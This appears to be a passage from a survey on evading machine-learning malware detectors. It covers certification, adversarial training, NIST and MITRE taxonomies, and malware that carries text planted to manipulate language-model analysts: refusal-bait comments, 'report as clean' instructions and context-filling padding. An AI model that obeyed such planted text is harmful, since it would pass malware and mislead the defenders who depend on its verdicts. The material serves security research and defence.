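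Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, smooth over features instead of bytes. They sort 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50 and make 50 random versions of the feature list, each with a fifth of the groups set to zero and noise added to the rest. The detector labels each version, and each label counts as a vote. Since 50 votes are only a sample, they use a confidence interval to estimate the share of all possible versions that would get the same label. At the usual 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that this share is at least about 93%.

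They defend against a metamorphic engine, a program that rewrites malware's instructions without changing what it does. Each group of features remains in about 80% of the versions, so an attacker who could change one group freely might change most of the votes. Counting votes as in the block example therefore gives no protection, and any guarantee has to assume that the features move only a limited distance, though a metamorphic engine may move them further.

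### New malware

A monotone score or a certificate protects only verdicts that the detector already gets right. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year. A monotone detector remains monotone as it ages, but if its feature list is fixed, it ignores new features and is likely to miss more malware. MalSets avoids that problem because it can read the name of any feature. A certificate shows that small changes to a file will not alter its verdict, which does not help if the file belongs to a new family and the verdict is wrong.

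Adversarial training has an extra problem, because retraining on new malware can undo it. McFadden and colleagues followed their detectors for three years:

| Detectors | F1 over three years | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly with attacked malware too | 49.0 | 0.6% |

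The attacker in this test never adapted to the hardened detectors, so the last row does not show that hardening solves the problem. When McFadden and colleagues trained new agents against detectors hardened once, evasion was 9.9% rather than 0.1%.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector designed to follow such changes. It converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Every month it is retrained on files from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled files from the current month, then tested on malware from the following month. One attacker knows the whole network and changes every pixel slightly, while the other sees only the detector's score and rewrites the program itself, using changes meant to keep it working. The table gives averages over five months and over false positive rates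 of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Hardened with | Evasion by pixel changes | Evasion by program changes | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Pixel changes to old and new malware | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Program changes to new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Program changes to old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on altered features did not protect this detector against altered programs, or vice versa. An image with every pixel changed may not correspond to any working program, so the 100% rates are less alarming than they look. The 12.9% rate for program changes is not reassuring about other detectors, since the same attack beat MalConv more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues think the image network misses small local changes.

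The study also found that attacked versions of the older malware were essential for defending against pixel changes. Against program changes they helped slightly, but the detector then caught less than half as much unaltered malware.

Some companies add a drift detector, a second program that flags files unlike the training data for an analyst to check. To evade both programs, malware must be classified as benign and also resemble the training data. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows a tenth of the training data, trains surrogate models on it, and computes one set of changes to apply to all malware. The attacker may only increase feature values. They used Windows files up to November 2019 and Android apps from 2019 and early 2020.

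Larger changes to a file worked better against the classifier alone, with evasion on the Windows data rising from 78% to 100%. When the drift detector CADE was also used, making a large change even larger could reduce the attacker's overall success. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class, and a heavily altered file can end up far from both malware and harmless software. Transcendent, another drift detector, can use the distance from the boundary between the classes, so it may rate the same file as typical of harmless software.

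These tests favoured CADE. The analyst could inspect 500 files, which was 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of its Android apps. The attacker optimised the changes against one surrogate at a time. An attacker who targeted the classifier and the drift detector together might do better. Yang and colleagues altered feature lists rather than files.

### Twenty added imports

In *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tries to make malware resemble a particular kind of harmless software, such as office or security tools. The detector's only input is a program's imports, the Windows functions that the program declares it will use. The attacker can add imports but not remove any, and uses a neural network to choose the additions separately for each file.

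The data consist of 3,799 Windows programs, 678 of them malicious. Before the attack, the detector caught 87.5% of the malware. The attack reduced this to 30% by adding 20 imports and to 5% by adding 50. Adding 20 imports common in the chosen kind of software reduced it only to 69%, and adding random imports had almost no effect. The results varied across the 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for 20 imports.

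Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the features and has representative data but does not know the detector's parameters. But in the experiment, the attacker also had the detector's training data and its probabilities for every file in that data, which few real attackers would have. Tests on ten real files give some evidence of evasion beyond feature lists. With 50 added imports, the average number of VirusTotal products that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3.

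A monotone detector would have completely stopped this attack on the import lists, since the attacker only adds to them. It would probably also have flagged more harmless software, but how much more is hard to estimate because the study reports recall and accuracy across six classes rather than a false positive rate.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

| | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Dautartas and colleagues |
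|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker knows** | The whole network, or only its scores | A tenth of the training data | The features, the training data and the detector's probabilities for it |
| **Attacker changes** | Pixels or programs | Feature lists, increases only | Import lists, additions only |
| **Data** | Windows, 2024 | Windows to 2019, Android 2019–2020 | 3,799 Windows programs |
| **False positive rate** | 0.5%, 1% and 2% | Not given | Not given |
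| **Evasion counted among** | Malware that all nine versions of the detector caught | All malware in the training data | All malware in the test data |

The false positive rate can change a result a great deal. In Li and colleagues' study, one hardened version missed 40% of attacked malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%, though part of the difference arose because the set of tested files also changed. The other two studies do not report a false positive rate, so their results cannot be compared with these.

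Evasion rates also depend on which malware is counted. Dautartas and colleagues report 70% evasion with 20 imports, but this includes malware that the detector missed before the attack. Among the malware it had caught, the rate is about 66%. Li and colleagues count only files that even their weakest detector caught, between 54 and 541 per test, so their evasion rates apply to the most recognisable malware.

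## Official taxonomies and malware analysis by language models, 2019 to 2026

Studies that describe attackers differently are hard to compare, and the US standards agency NIST has tried since 2019 to give them a common vocabulary. Its first attempt drew directly on Huang et al. and Papernot et al.

### The NIST draft of 2019

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) merged the schemes of more than a dozen earlier papers. It divided the field into attacks, defences and consequences, to match the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts that organisations consider in a risk assessment.

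Huang et al.'s influence axis became a division between attacks on training, also called "causative", and attacks on testing, also called "exploratory". Papernot et al.'s four goals, from confidence reduction to source/target misclassification, became four kinds of integrity violation.

Tabassi and colleagues reduced the five capability levels to three. A black-box attacker has only samples or an oracle. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the model's design, weights, training method or training data. A white-box attacker knows all of it. This taxonomy separates the design from the weights, which Papernot et al. had combined under "architecture".

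The draft also separates an attack's consequences from the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues reason that the consequences depend on the defences too, and may not be what the attacker wanted.

Its list of defences was already out of date because it included distillation and gradient masking as ways to make a model more robust. Carlini and Wagner had broken distillation, and Athalye and colleagues had broken several defences that masked gradients. Tabassi and colleagues do warn that an attacker could get around such defences with a surrogate model.

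### The 2025 edition

NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new report, which Vassilev and colleagues revised in 2025. In November 2026, NIST's page for the report listed a corrected file and one known error, but no later edition. The table shows what happened to the older categories.

| Earlier papers | NIST draft, 2019 | NIST report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Causative or exploratory (Huang et al.) | Training or testing, with the old names as synonyms | Training-time or deployment-time |
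| Integrity: harmful inputs get accepted (Huang et al.) | Any wrong or less confident output | Output that serves the attacker's objective |
| Availability: too many errors for the system to be usable (Huang et al.) | Output too poor, slow or hard to obtain | Loss of timely and reliable access |
| Privacy (Huang et al.) | Confidentiality, which includes privacy | Privacy, which includes secrets about the model |
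| Targeted or indiscriminate (Huang et al.) | "Indiscriminate" appears in the glossary only | No separate axis |
| Four goals (Papernot et al.) | Four integrity violations | Targeted or untargeted evasion |
| Five capability levels (Papernot et al.) | Black, gray or white box | Black, gray or white box, plus a separate list of capabilities |

One document now uses "targeted" in both of its older senses, Huang et al.'s for poisoning attacks and Papernot et al.'s for evasion attacks.

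Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for classifiers. The first five are control of the training data, the test inputs, the model's parameters and its source code, and the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of poisoned examples. The list separates what the attacker knows from what the attacker can do more clearly than Papernot et al.'s grid did. Like Huang et al.'s axes, it leaves out the size of the change.

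Vassilev and colleagues treat generative models, such as chatbots, separately. They keep violations of availability, integrity and privacy as attacker goals and add misuse, which means getting a model to produce output that its owner has tried to prevent. They also add an attacker capability called resource control, meaning control over documents, web pages or other material that the model processes.

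Resource control allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model into material it will read. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that an attacker entered as data. Malware authors have resource control whenever a language model examines their files, because they wrote the files.

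### Cataloguing techniques

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues specific attack techniques in a knowledge base called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS also records how much evidence there is for each technique, whereas a NIST category covers anything an attacker could do in principle.

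MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define three levels of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it, whether or not it worked. ATLAS therefore includes techniques that nobody has seen in a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite several ATLAS cases in which researchers evaded commercial security products, including a malware detector, and note that none led to attacks in the wild.

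### Text planted for AI analysts

Some security tools now use a language model to help analyse malware. They extract readable text or reconstructed code from a file and send it to the model with a question. The model gives a verdict or explains what part of the file does. Some malware authors have responded by adding text intended for the model.

The security company ESET gave the name GuardBreaker to a technique it found in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads another malicious program. A comment in the script, which has no effect when the script runs, contains a request that language models normally refuse on safety grounds. ESET thinks the group wanted a language model analyzing the script to refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code.

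ESET also describes cases that other companies found in public collections of software packages. In one, the planted text was an instruction for any model reading the file to report the package as clean. In another, the file contained a short phrase repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would hit its limit on input length before it reached the harmful part.

ESET's account names no product that GuardBreaker defeated. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting had identified no such model or product by early September. The evidence shows that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but it does not show that the trick worked.

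*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) gives some evidence about how often such text works. Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That rate is high for text that takes almost no effort to add, but it covers only the best techniques and doesn't measure how often products fail in use.

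The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, has a two-line comment that falsely describes the script as harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors. So the idea spread, though people may have copied the comment without knowing whether it worked.

Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it must be readable. A defender can then treat the text as a sign of malware, as the invented five-feature detector could by giving it a positive weight. But Talos finds its samples by searching for such text, so the collection cannot show how much the search misses.

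Other experiments, though small, show that readable text can escape a filter. In *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), Crawford and colleagues tested a filter on the output of a tool that analysts use to examine compiled programs. The filter caught all 20 attacks in lists of the programs' text, but only 15 of 24 planted in functions that the tool had turned back into code. When the attacks were adapted to the filter, 13 of 20 got past it.

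Defenders often rely on filters outside the model because the model would otherwise have to follow instructions and detect unauthorised ones at the same time. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) states that no earlier academic work had examined defences against text planted in compiled programs to manipulate the AI agents that analyse them.

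### Classifying the attack

In Huang et al.'s terms, planted text is an exploratory attack because it targets a trained model without changing the training data. Text that causes the model to label malware harmless is an integrity attack. All these cases fall under Vassilev and colleagues' category of indirect prompt injection.

Specificity is harder to assign. UAC-0099 prepared its script for an attack on a particular target, which suggests the attack was targeted. The FRUITSHELL comment could go into any script, but each person who copied it presumably cared most about their own script. Huang et al.'s axis also doesn't cover whether the same change works on many files, which Vassilev and colleagues call a universal attack, or against many models, which they call a transferable attack.

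The attacker needs only to guess that a language model will read the file and to know roughly how such models behave. Papernot et al.'s weakest attacker has a collection of inputs with the target's outputs, so their grid has no level for someone who has never seen the target respond. Such an attacker could still test the text on a publicly available model as a ready-made surrogate.

The attacker also needs little power to change the file. A comment in a script never runs, so adding one leaves the malware working, which satisfies the hardest of Pierazzi and colleagues' constraints. The attack does worse on plausibility and robustness to preprocessing, because a person who opens the file may notice the text at once, and a defender can delete comments before giving the file to the model.

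### Refusals and distances

The effect of a refusal, which is neither a "malicious" nor a "benign" verdict, depends on how the rest of the system handles it. If the system lets through every file that raises no alarm, the malware passes, as it would after a false negative. If it sends the file to a human analyst, GuardBreaker draws attention to the malware it was meant to hide. ESET therefore recommends that missing output trigger further checks.

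That rule makes an availability attack possible. Someone could put similar text into thousands of harmless files and give analysts more work than they can handle. ESET mentions a related risk, that attackers might gain time by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. The 2019 draft separates consequences from intent, which is useful here because the same text can produce a missed infection, an early warning or a backlog.

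Refusals also complicate detection rates. Suppose a model examines 100 malicious files, flags 80, labels 10 benign and refuses 10. It has flagged 80% of all the files and 89% of those it classified. If analysts correctly identify every refused file, the model and analysts together catch 90%. A study that reports only one of these figures has to explain how it counted the refusals.

Measuring the size of the change is another problem, because there is no natural distance between two texts. The FRUITSHELL comment has about 150 characters and the package that repeated a phrase added far more text, but neither length indicates how strongly the text would affect a model. A certificate covering 128 inserted bytes, as in the earlier example of random deletion, would not cover even the FRUITSHELL comment.

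Measuring differences in meaning does not solve this. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that blocked the word answered the request when it contained the picture. Vassilev and colleagues put the distance in meaning between the word and the picture at zero, so the attack would count as no change under a budget based on meaning.

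### A threat model from 2026

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, proposes a malware detector called MAGMA that includes "uncertain" as a third verdict. It works as follows:

1. Convert a program into low-level instructions and into reconstructed source code.
2. Search a database for similar functions from known malware.
3. Ask several copies of the same language model for a verdict, with some randomness in their answers.
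4. Calculate how strong the evidence is and how much the copies disagree.

The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the votes. If a share p of the copies vote "malicious", it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Ten identical votes give an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47, and an even split gives 1. MAGMA returns "uncertain" if the entropy reaches a threshold or if the evidence is neither strong nor weak enough for a verdict. To succeed, an attacker must keep the malware working, make the evidence look weak and avoid disagreement among the copies.

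The table compares Karbab's assumptions with the older lists.

| | Karbab's assumption | Comparison with 2011 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | The attacker cannot poison the database | Exploratory only, as in Papernot et al. |
| **Violation** | The attacker wants a confident "benign" verdict | Integrity; overloading the human reviewers is not a goal |
| **Knowledge** | The design is known, but the database, weights and prompts are secret | Huang et al. also expected attackers to know the algorithm, and thought data the easiest part to keep secret |
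| **Access** | The attacker sees verdicts and confidence scores | Papernot et al.'s oracle, plus knowledge of the design |
| **Power to change** | Replace instructions, add unused code and reorder blocks, within a budget | Huang et al.'s alteration model |

This threat model is more complete than many earlier ones, and it requires the altered malware to work. The budget is its weakest part. Karbab writes it as Δ ≤ ε but does not define in the threat model how to measure Δ. Changes that stop the software from reconstructing the program's code exceed the budget, so the limit partly reflects what MAGMA can process rather than what an attacker can do. The threat model also sets no fixed number of queries, although Huang et al. had recommended a fixed number as a more practical basis for measuring security.

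Neither the permitted changes nor the exclusions include planted text. According to Karbab's description, the copies receive the program's own code as well as the retrieved functions, so text inside the program might reach them. Because they are copies of one model with the same prompt, text that misleads one will probably mislead the others. If it instead misled each of five copies independently 35% of the time, all five would wrongly vote "benign" in only about 0.5% of cases. A unanimous wrong vote has an entropy of 0, which MAGMA would treat as certainty, although its measure of evidence might still prevent a "benign" verdict.

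Using several agents can make planted instructions more effective. *When Binaries Talk Back* cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which such instructions caused code to run in 2–4% of attempts against single agents and 72–80% against Magentic-One, a system whose agents delegate work to one another. MAGMA's copies vote separately, so they may avoid this weakness.
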